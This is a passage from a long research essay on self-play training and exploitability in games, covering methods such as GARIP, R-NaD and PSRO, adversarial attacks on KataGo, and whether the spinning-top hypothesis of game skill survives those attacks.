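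In most games, that pull makes the fixed point somewhat more random than the equilibrium and therefore exploitable. Matching pennies is an exception because its equilibrium is already an equal mixture.

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies methods that pull the policy towards a reference policy instead. An older method, MMD, keeps the reference fixed, for example at an equal mixture. R-NaD uses a copy of the learner's policy and refreshes it at regular intervals. The GARIP method uses a running average of the learner's past policies.

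The disc game shows why an average might work. Self-play circles the centre, so the average of its past positions is closer to the centre than its current position. Pulling the policy towards this average can therefore turn the circle into an inward spiral. Savcı proves that GARIP converges in this way when it starts close to an equilibrium that uses every action, but only conjectures that it converges from further away. If the pull is too strong in a large game, the policy and its average can settle together on a strategy that is still exploitable.

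Savcı calculated exact exploitability for several payoff tables after 5,000 steps. The figures below are the sum of the two players' shortfalls, not the average, so the maximum for rock-paper-scissors is 2.

| Game | Plain self-play | MMD | R-NaD | GARIP | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1.999 | 0.0000 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0247 |
| Random 10×10 table | 2.522 | 0.1207 | 0.0944 | 0.0028 | 0.0283 |
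| Random 12×6 table | 2.101 | 0.1400 | 0.0617 | 0.0052 | 0.0169 |

Plain self-play ended almost as exploitable as possible in rock-paper-scissors. MMD did perfectly in that game, probably because an equal mixture of the three moves is already the equilibrium, but it did much worse on the random tables.

The methods ranked similarly in two small poker games. In Leduc poker, which has 288 distinguishable situations, exploitability was 0.074 for GARIP, 0.23 for R-NaD and 0.55 for MMD. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker, had reached 0.116 after the same number of iterations and was still improving. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, GARIP reached 0.076 and R-NaD 0.30. Fictitious play with exact best responses did better than both, at 0.043.

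GARIP's lead over R-NaD comes from comparing them at their default settings. Savcı found that they tied on the payoff tables when both were carefully tuned, and expects tuning to close much of the gap in poker too. GARIP is still easier to tune. A reference that is too old pulls the learner back to an outdated policy. In the Coin Game, a small test game for two learners, this made R-NaD exploitable in 10 of 40 runs at a common setting. GARIP, with a reference of the same average age, was exploitable in none of its 40 runs.

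Poker also shows that low exploitability is possible in a game people play. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program Cepheus solved two-player limit Texas hold'em with a version of CFR. That method works through the game's situations systematically, which isn't feasible in Go.

### Hidden-information games with millions of situations

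Leduc poker is so small that a learner meets the same situations again and again. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents programs that calculate exact exploitability in five larger games. One is liar's dice, in which players bid on all the dice but see only their own. The other four are versions of 3×3 Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, yet the calculation takes less than two minutes.

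Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven training methods. Three were ordinary policy-gradient methods, which play against the current policy and make successful actions more likely, with a bonus for randomness. The others were R-NaD, PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play and a neural version of CFR. For each game, they tried 50 settings per method with three random seeds each, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps across all games.

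The policy-gradient methods were the least exploitable overall. R-NaD and neural fictitious play occasionally did as well, but PSRO mostly did badly and the neural version of CFR was never competitive. Matches between the trained agents ranked the methods in a similar order.

PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs of 3×3 Dark Hex, where the first player can always win with perfect play. A player who can guarantee a win doesn't need to randomise, so PSRO only had to find a single winning strategy rather than the right mixture of strategies.

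These results contradict the common view that self-play must be combined with game-theoretic methods when information is hidden. The amount of randomness matters, though. Rudolph and colleagues used a larger bonus for randomness than is usual in single-player problems, and they suggest that self-play may have looked weak in earlier studies partly because the bonus was too low.

The comparison may be unfair to PSRO. It has to train a new agent every round, so 10 million steps leave little training for each one. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and four of their five games are similar to each other. They also tuned methods they expected to lose, but they published every run so others could check.

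### Board games where plain self-play did best and worst

Savcı also tested the methods on four board games with no hidden information. These games are too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so Savcı froze each trained agent and trained a new opponent against it. None of the agents used search. The table gives the new opponent's average win rate over eight runs, so a lower number means the frozen agent was less exploitable.

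| Game | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play | MMD | R-NaD | GARIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex, 11×11 | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

A moving reference made agents much harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi played on a 3×4 board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and also the strongest, beating GARIP in 59% of their games and R-NaD in 67%.

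All four games have optimal strategies that need no randomness, so self-play need not cycle in any of them. Savcı argues that plain self-play cycles in Connect Four and Othello but not in Animal Shogi, so a moving reference only hinders the learner there. The evidence is that exploitability fell further during training in Animal Shogi than in the other two games. In Animal Shogi, new opponents won 52% of games against an early checkpoint, 35% against a later one and 28% against the final one. Their win rate fell only from 90% to 82% in Connect Four and from 97% to 93% in Othello.

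But slow learning would also produce a flat curve. The curve was flat in Hex too, and Savcı attributes that to a learner too weak for the game, not to cycling. Playing the Connect Four checkpoints against each other would be a better test for cycling. The proposed rule is still tentative because plain self-play clearly improved in only one game.

The win rates also depend on how long the new opponents trained. They had 400 rounds of updates, compared with 1,000 for the agents in the first three games. A win rate of 43% shows that GARIP's Connect Four agent withstood an attack trained for 400 rounds, but one trained for longer might succeed.

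### Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of training agents for the video game Street Fighter II. Both players control the same character, Ryu, and see only the screen. All the agents started from a policy that had learned to beat the game's toughest scripted opponent.

In independent learning, the method closest to plain self-play, the left-hand and right-hand players each train against the other's current version. The two-speed method is the same except that one player learns much more slowly. The other three methods keep a population of opponents. To measure exploitability, Li and colleagues froze the best agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving.

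| Method | Training steps, millions (left / right) | Best Elo (left / right) | New opponent's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
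| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Scripted opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

The league is modelled on AlphaStar's and includes exploiters. On the left side, its best agent was rated 600 points above the best agent from independent learning, so under the Elo formula it should win about 97% of games between them. New opponents still beat the league agent 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the independent-learning agent. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the league agent was much stronger but not clearly more robust.

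At one stage of the league's training, the current left-side main agent beat every opponent in the right-side population, including the exploiters, except its direct counterpart. Li and colleagues then trained a new opponent, which still won almost every game against the league's best agent. The defended Go programs were also vulnerable to newly trained adversaries.

People could beat the agents too. Guarding and throwing low kicks at the right moment worked fairly consistently.

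These results are not evidence about superhuman play, because the scripted opponent that comes with the game had a higher rating than nearly all of the agents, and than all of them on the right side. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that agents of middling strength will be part of many cycles. The win rates are also so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the methods. The amount of training each new opponent needed before it started winning would be more informative.

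### Equal strength but different exploitability

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) gives a clearer case of agents with similar strength but different exploitability in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The game's champion, ByteRL, learned through a version of fictitious play and chooses moves with a neural network, without search.

Haluška and Schmid (2024) trained an opponent that beat ByteRL in about 90% of games. Rubin repeated this attack and got a win rate of 90.1%.

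Rubin then built a search agent whose network learned by imitating games that other programs had played against themselves. On each turn, the agent samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards, plans a whole turn, simulates the opponent's reply in each version and picks the plan with the best average result. The search evaluates each version as if the players could see all the cards, a theoretical flaw that might have made the agent easier to exploit.

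| Agent | Win rate against ByteRL | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled versions | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 sampled versions | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The first search agent and ByteRL look equally strong, but trained attackers' win rates against them differ by 28 percentage points. Measured as win rate minus loss rate, exploitability is at least 0.80 for ByteRL and at least 0.24 for the search agent. A match between two agents only tests how each handles the other's style, whereas a trained attacker looks for whatever an agent handles worst, which the other agent may never do.

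However, the two columns don't describe quite the same agents, and Rubin warns against comparing across them. For the matches against ByteRL, both search agents sampled 64 versions and had to guess which cards were in the opponent's deck, but during the attacks they knew the deck. Knowing it raises the win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the agents that faced the attacks were probably somewhat stronger than ByteRL.

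That difference in strength is too small to explain the results. A 59.6% win rate is worth about 70 Elo points. If Elo's assumptions held, an attacker that beats ByteRL 90% of the time would beat an agent 70 points stronger about 86% of the time. The actual win rate against the agent with 64 samples was 69%.

It is less certain that search caused the improvement. Rubin's agents differ from ByteRL in both their networks and their use of search, and Rubin didn't attack any of these networks with search switched off. Search clearly makes the agent stronger. The version that played under competition time limits won 51.4% of games against ByteRL with search and 26.8% without it.

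The attack may also have been less suited to agents that search. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' attackers did far better when they started against a victim without search and gradually moved up to victims with more. Rubin used the same attack method for all three agents and ran it once for each. The agent with 64 samples lost to its attacker more often than the one with 16. A larger search would normally help, so this difference could be variation between runs.

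### Tests of larger populations

If new adversaries succeed because an agent has trained against too few kinds of opponent, training it against more opponents should help. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this in two simple games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained one main agent against n opponents, alternating between improving the main agent and the opponents. They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it.

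In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained self-play agents for 25 million steps, and on average an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps to start beating one. Some of these agents were much harder to beat than others. Adversaries needed more training to beat main agents trained with populations of 20 to 80, and the larger the population, the more training they needed.

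The defence used much more computation because every opponent trained for as long as the main agent. With 20 opponents, the total is 21 × 25 million = 525 million steps. Adversaries could train for at most 50 million steps, so any that succeeded used less than 10% of the defender's total, compared with close to 60% against plain self-play. Tseng and colleagues compared the attacker's computation with the developer's in Go, and by that measure these defended agents were easier to exploit than the undefended ones.

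In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Adversaries couldn't exploit self-play agents in the basic version, but they could after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other messages that had no direct effect on the game. The attack worked well only for the player who knew the target, perhaps because that player can mislead the other by how it moves.

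Population training also defended against this attack, but using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. The channel gives players many more ways to behave without changing the rules of movement or scoring. A game may therefore become easier to exploit because the learner faces more unfamiliar behaviour, even if good play is no more complicated. Go allows vastly more unfamiliar behaviour than Simple Push.

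The opponents in these populations differed only in their random starting weights, which may not produce much variety. PSRO and the league choose opponents more systematically, but they barely reduced exploitability in Street Fighter. In the games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, PSRO did worse than ordinary policy-gradient methods. Populations can help, but these experiments don't show that they remove weaknesses reliably or with little compute.

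### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and football

AlphaStar is the best-known system that trained against a population, or league, of agents. Ding's (2026) thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the three kinds of agent in this type of league. Main agents play themselves and all earlier versions of the agents in the league. Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents. League exploiters train against all the earlier agents to find weaknesses the whole league shares.

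AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank on StarCraft II's public ladder. Li and colleagues' league is a poor guide to how exploitable AlphaStar was, because the league had only four agents on each side and ran on a single server. AlphaStar's early imitation of human games also gave it experience with human styles. However, StarCraft II agents can be vulnerable to adversaries trained to exploit them. Czempin and Gleave cite a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues that trained such adversaries, though not against AlphaStar.

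OpenAI Five's case is closer to KataGo's. It learned Dota 2 through large-scale self-play and beat OG, the reigning world champions. Human players still found the exploits that Czarnecki and colleagues mention, so even in a game very different from Go, a program that beats the best team can lose to an unusual approach. But these exploits may have been much less severe than the cyclic-group attack.

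Researchers can also look for weaknesses by changing the starting position instead of the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis by Mikayel Samvelyan, does this for TiZero, a strong agent for a football video game. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and searches each one for starting positions where TiZero does much worse than some reference agent would. In one example, TiZero mishandles the offside rule. An opponent can exploit such mistakes only if it can bring about these positions in a normal game.

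### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the game, and the opponent discovers each piece's identity only through play. DeepMind trained its agent DeepNash with R-NaD, a method meant to stop self-play from cycling. DeepNash reached the level of human experts in 2022.

Its successor Ataraxos plays far better than any human, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes how it works. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both through self-play from scratch. Regularisation is strong early in training and weaker later, so the policy can first avoid cycling and then approach equilibrium. A third network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search uses these estimates to improve each move.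 Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

Ataraxos's search could have a weakness similar to KataGo's. The network that estimates hidden pieces learned from the program's own games, so it might misjudge an opponent's pieces when their arrangement is very unusual. But self-play in Stratego strongly rewards varying the arrangements, because a predictable player loses the advantage of hidden pieces. Training an adversary against the finished program could test whether this produces enough variety.

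More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent used plain policy-gradient self-play, with no population of agents and no search, and trained for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

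Straka and colleagues found that the agent consistently played better when they averaged its network weights over recent training. The guarantees for fictitious play don't cover averaged weights, but averaging may smooth out short-term changes in the policy, and it takes almost no extra computation.

The agent also played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. This is better evidence of robustness than a short match, because many people had time to look for weaknesses and a simple trick that beat it would probably have spread. But public play can still miss a weakness, since KataGo's years of public use didn't reveal the cyclic-group attack.

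## Whether the Go attacks contradict the claim

Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis. They argue that if Go gets more transitive with skill, comparisons involving a program as capable as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Yet their adversary beats KataGo and loses to most amateurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of human–machine teams in chess, similarly describes the result as "a violation of transitivity in game skill".

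The argument needs three premises:

- KataGo is part of a non-transitive cycle.
- KataGo is highly skilled, in the sense of "skill" that the hypothesis uses.
- If the hypothesis were true, cycles involving highly skilled players would be rare.

The cycle is well established, since novices have beaten the adversary and other people have reproduced the attack. But we can infer little from it about how common such cycles are, because Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for one. The dispute is about the other two premises.

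### Cycles that include a weak player

Czarnecki and colleagues define the width of the spinning top as the number of cycles at a given level of transitive strength, so their hypothesis is about players of similar strength. Wang and colleagues write about comparisons "involving" strong players, which also covers games between a strong player and a weak one. The cycle with KataGo also includes a novice and an adversary that ranks around 17 kyu. A defender of the hypothesis can say that this cycle passes through the wide middle of the spinning top, where everyone already expected cycles.

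If Nash clusters measure skill, the adversary can be less skilled than KataGo and still beat it, because a strategy in a weak cluster may beat one in a strong cluster. This can't happen in a layered game, where all members of a cycle share a layer. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so all three would be in the same layer. Anyone who loses to KataGo but beats the novice would be in it too, because a player from a stronger layer wouldn't lose to KataGo and one from a weaker layer wouldn't beat the novice. That layer would contain almost every human Go player, from people who have played for a few months to the world champion.

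Czarnecki and colleagues say that real strategies don't fall into neat layers, so the Go attacks don't refute their hypothesis. But they used the layers to explain why strong learners need few training opponents, and that explanation doesn't work for Go, where the attacks imply such a large layer.

Cycles can also form without a weak player. Pelrine used the attack as a strong amateur, and in one cycle from the nine rounds of attack and defence, two of the three members are superhuman. One could probably build a program that plays like KataGo but switches to the cyclic-group attack when its opponent's moves look like KataGo's. It would play nearly as well as KataGo against most opponents and would also beat KataGo. Nobody seems to have built such a program. The switch might come too late for the attack to work, though Pelrine set the trap while playing ordinary Go on the rest of the board.

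### Most pairings still follow a ranking

A defender of the claim can also point to the word "mostly". Suppose 100 players form a perfect ranking, and an adversary beats the top 20 but loses to the other 80. Every three-player cycle then consists of the adversary, one of the top 20 and one of the other 80. These cycles make up 1,600 of the 166,650 possible groups of three, or about 1%. The other 99% are transitive, even though each of the top 20 loses to an adversary that all 80 weaker players beat.

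The attack therefore barely weakens the hypothesis as a claim about typical pairings. However, the results between strong programs fit a single scale less well than their order suggests. A member of Wang's team discusses the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A player who beat the top-ranked human that often would be rated about 3245, among the best 250 in the world, but the adversary loses to weak amateurs.

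KataGo is also probably not the only strong program with this weakness. Wu reports in the same discussion that he tried test positions on three other independent programs in the style of AlphaZero (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo), and that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups.

Typical pairings matter for ranking programs but much less for judging whether a program is safe to rely on, because an attacker doesn't choose opponents at random.

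### How far KataGo is from perfect play

Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to fade as play approaches the equilibrium, and KataGo may be a long way from it. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. It uses 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each puzzle, it is White's turn and White can win by half a point. Most of the board is already settled in these positions, so they should be much simpler than a typical middle game.

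A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400, its success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle that it never solved, KataGo eventually gave almost all its visits to a losing move and rated every move, including the winning one, as probably lost. In another, it found a winning move with a moderate search but abandoned that move with a longer search.

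KataGo did better on easier positions taken from perfectly played endgames. With 500 visits, it won 90.8% of its winning positions against the exact solver.

The mistakes in these puzzles are very small, so they prove that KataGo is imperfect but don't show by how much. Still, a program that makes mistakes when only a few points are left to contest probably makes larger ones in the middle game, where no solver can check its moves. So KataGo could be far stronger than every human and still be well below the narrow upper part of the spinning top.

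Saying that KataGo is still in the wide part, where cycles are common, is a good defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful. Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that plain self-play worked for AlphaZero because search and a good network start the learner high up, where there are few cycles. If KataGo is still in the wide part, then AlphaZero, which has the same basic design, probably was too, and its success needs another explanation. The hypothesis would also give no reason to expect any existing Go program to be hard to exploit.

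### Adding an adversary to the five-strategy game

The five-strategy game had a champion, a rock-paper-scissors trio and a loser, each forming its own cluster. This version adds an adversary that beats the champion and the loser but loses to every member of the trio. The last column gives each strategy's average result against a mixture that plays the champion and the adversary with probability 1/3 each and each member of the trio with probability 1/9.

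| Payoff to the row | Champion | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Loser | Adversary | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Loser | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Adversary | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

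The probabilities add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 3/9 = 1. The champion wins 3/9 from the trio and loses 1/3 to the adversary, for a total of 0. Rock, paper and scissors each lose 1/3 to the champion, win 1/3 from the adversary and break even against the trio. The adversary wins 1/3 from the champion and loses 3/9 to the trio. No strategy earns more than 0 against the mixture, so it is an equilibrium, and it is the only one because no two different strategies draw.

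The top cluster now contains five strategies instead of one, and the second contains only the loser. The game used to look like a spinning top but is now widest at the top, even though the champion still beats every strategy it beat before.

A sample of five of these six strategies looks like a spinning top only if the adversary is the one left out. Without the loser, all five form one cluster. Without the champion or any one of the trio, the clusters have sizes three, one and one. A researcher could easily leave out the adversary, because on average results it ranks fifth of the six, below the whole trio.

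The cluster sizes also don't reflect how often the adversary wins. If its average margin over the champion is m instead of 1, the equilibrium gives the champion and the adversary a probability of 1/(2 + m) each and the trio m/(2 + m) between them. For m = 0.44, the margin against KataGo at ten million visits, the champion and the adversary get 41% each and the trio gets 18%. All five strategies stay in the top cluster for any m above 0, so giving the champion more search would not shrink that cluster until the adversary stopped winning on balance.

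But the example doesn't settle the dispute in Wang's favour. Go has an unbeatable strategy, even if nobody knows it. Adding a perfect player who beats all six strategies gives clusters of sizes one, five and one, which is a spinning top again. Whether a table has the right shape can therefore depend on whether it includes one strange opponent and one perfect one. Researchers can find the strange opponent by training adversaries, but nobody can supply a perfect player on a full-size board.

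### What "height" means

The defences above rely on different measures of height. The adversary is weak only if height means something like average results, and by that measure KataGo is near the top. The defence that KataGo is far from the top requires height to mean closeness to the equilibrium instead.

| Measure of height | KataGo | Adversary | What follows from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
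| Average results or Elo | High | Low | A high position does not protect against a low one |
| Nash clusters, with the adversary in the table and no perfect player | Top cluster | Top cluster | The top is wider than it looked |
| Exploitability | Low, since it is easy to exploit | Low | Nothing about the top |

The attack does not contradict the version of the hypothesis in the bottom row, but that version is close to true by definition. If "near the top" means having an exploitability of at most 0.01, then no opponent beats such a strategy by more than 0.01 on average, so any cycles among these strategies have margins no larger than that. This holds in every symmetric zero-sum game, including the disc game, which Czarnecki and colleagues give as an example of a game without the spinning-top shape.

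Defining skill by Nash clusters is less circular. Random tables and Blotto have wide top clusters, so the hypothesis can be false when stated in terms of clusters. But nobody can compute the clusters of full-board Go. Whenever a strong program loses to a weak one, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the loser must have been in a lower cluster than people thought, so no upset could count against the hypothesis.

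A NeurIPS reviewer of Czarnecki and colleagues' paper raised a related worry, finding it hard to imagine a game of skill with any other shape and asking what an hourglass-shaped game would be like. The six-strategy table above is a partial answer, since it has better and worse players and is widest at the top. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to fix the measure of height, for example as Elo from ordinary games, before looking for cycles.

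### One hole is enough

Suppose the top really is narrow and a program has nearly reached it. It may still be fully exploitable.

Suppose a player without randomness moves perfectly except in one position, which it could win but where it always blunders. If its own moves allow this position to arise, an opponent who knows the route can reach it in every game the player has as that colour, because the player always answers the same moves in the same way. One such position for each colour is enough for the player to lose every game, which makes its exploitability 1.

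Ordinary testing would not find the weakness. If exposing it takes 30 particular moves by the opponent, and a typical opponent would choose each with probability 1/3, it would come up about once in 200 trillion games. The player would still top every rating list. High average strength therefore doesn't limit how exploitable a player can be.

Experiments have also found less extreme gaps between strength and exploitability. *FootsiesGym* (2026) introduces a simple fighting game for testing self-play methods. In its experiments, a method that picks harder past opponents more often had a positive score against every other method, yet it was not significantly less exploitable than ordinary self-play. Another method also beat ordinary self-play but lost to trained exploiters more consistently than ordinary self-play did. For this reason, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with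 Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks and have exploitable quirks of their own.

Self-play can easily miss a weakness that takes a long sequence of moves to expose. One special attack in *FootsiesGym* requires a player to hold the attack action for 15 steps in a row and then release it in the right direction. A player choosing actions at random would manage this about once in 100,000 attempts, so a learner has few chances to discover the attack or practise against it.

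A single narrow weakness wouldn't matter much in practice, though. An attacker would have to find it, and the player could make it harder to reach by varying its moves. If the player chose at random between two equally good moves at each of those 30 turns, and only one of the two let the attack continue, the attacker would reach the weakness in about one in a billion games.

KataGo's weakness is broader than the one in the one-hole argument. Rings can form in many places and in many ways, and Pelrine exploited the weakness without predicting the program's exact moves. The one-hole argument proves that a program's strength guarantees nothing about its exploitability, but the experiments were needed to show that KataGo's weakness was broad enough for people to exploit.

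### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, described KataGo with search as "near-superhuman". The final version calls it superhuman and reports wins against it when it used far more search.

The usual case for the label depends on transitivity. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* points out that AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 didn't prove that it was better than him overall. But a version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The argument is that if the May version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the October version would beat him more than half the time. This adds up rating gaps, as Elo does. It is a reasonable estimate for ordinary play, but it can't rule out that someone might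 know a trick that works against the October version.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects the label "superhuman". Its author first titled the post *Go has been un-solved* but renamed it after readers objected that nobody had ever solved Go. A game is solved when we know the result of perfect play, a much higher standard than beating every human.

One commenter also found the original title misleading because people had beaten KataGo with a strategy found by another program, which had used a sizeable fraction of the compute needed to train KataGo. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that the match score is what counts. If a computer found a refutation of one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings and a player used it to beat him, the player would get the credit.

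The commenter answered that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, it would be unclear who had really won. The author instead argued that a person who memorises a few moves that happen to make the opponent collapse hasn't outplayed anyone, but that Pelrine learned a general idea and had to work out how to apply it in each game. That seems to me an accurate description of Pelrine's games, but it does not make him better at Go than KataGo in any other respect.

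In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus takes the result as a sign that deep learning lacks conceptual depth. He quotes Stuart Russell, one of Wang's co-authors, who told the *Financial Times* that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Others still use the word "superhuman" but qualify it. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave says his team has started to write "typically superhuman", and Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

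Wu's version is the most accurate, but an average depends on the opponents. KataGo's record was superhuman when nobody knew the attack. If every strong amateur had learned it and the developers had not responded, the same network would have had a much worse record.

The qualified sense also fits what people still expect of self-play. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that self-play in Go and chess will reach a superhuman level, given enough compute and a large enough model. The attack doesn't contradict this prediction, which is true of average play but would be false if "superhuman" meant that no human could win.

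### Where the readings make different predictions

If KataGo is still in the wide part of the spinning top, exploits should become rarer as programs approach perfect play. If strong play allows just as many cycles, a new adversary should be able to beat each generation using about the same share of that generation's training compute. Researchers could test this by training a separate adversary from scratch against each of a series of checkpoints that use the same search settings and have had no special training on rings.

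The existing figures come from defended networks, where successful attacks still needed roughly a tenth as much compute as KataGo's training. That slightly favours the second prediction. However, Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against a defended network than against the original, and they think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could require too much compute to be practical.

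Testing the claim on small boards would take less compute. KataGo should be much closer to perfect play on a 7×7 board than on a full one, so if the top is narrow, even an adversary trained specifically for 7×7 should fail. If self-play leaves exploitable gaps at any level short of perfection, that adversary should find another way to win. The original adversary fails on boards smaller than 12×12, but this doesn't settle the question because its attack needs space to form rings.

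Researchers could also reward an adversary for beating both KataGo and a range of other strong programs. If cycles at this level always run through weak players, the adversary should have to give up the exploit as its general play improves. If it kept the exploit and also learned to beat the other programs, there would be a cycle among strong players that the wide middle could not explain.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that could never learn the general concept of a ring. It would learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second, so attacker and defender would cycle through the four corners forever. The nine rounds of attack and defence partly tested this prediction. The victims kept losing to new kinds of ring, but they mostly still beat the earlier adversaries. However, their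 training data included the old games, so a run without those games would be a fairer test of whether defended programs cycle.
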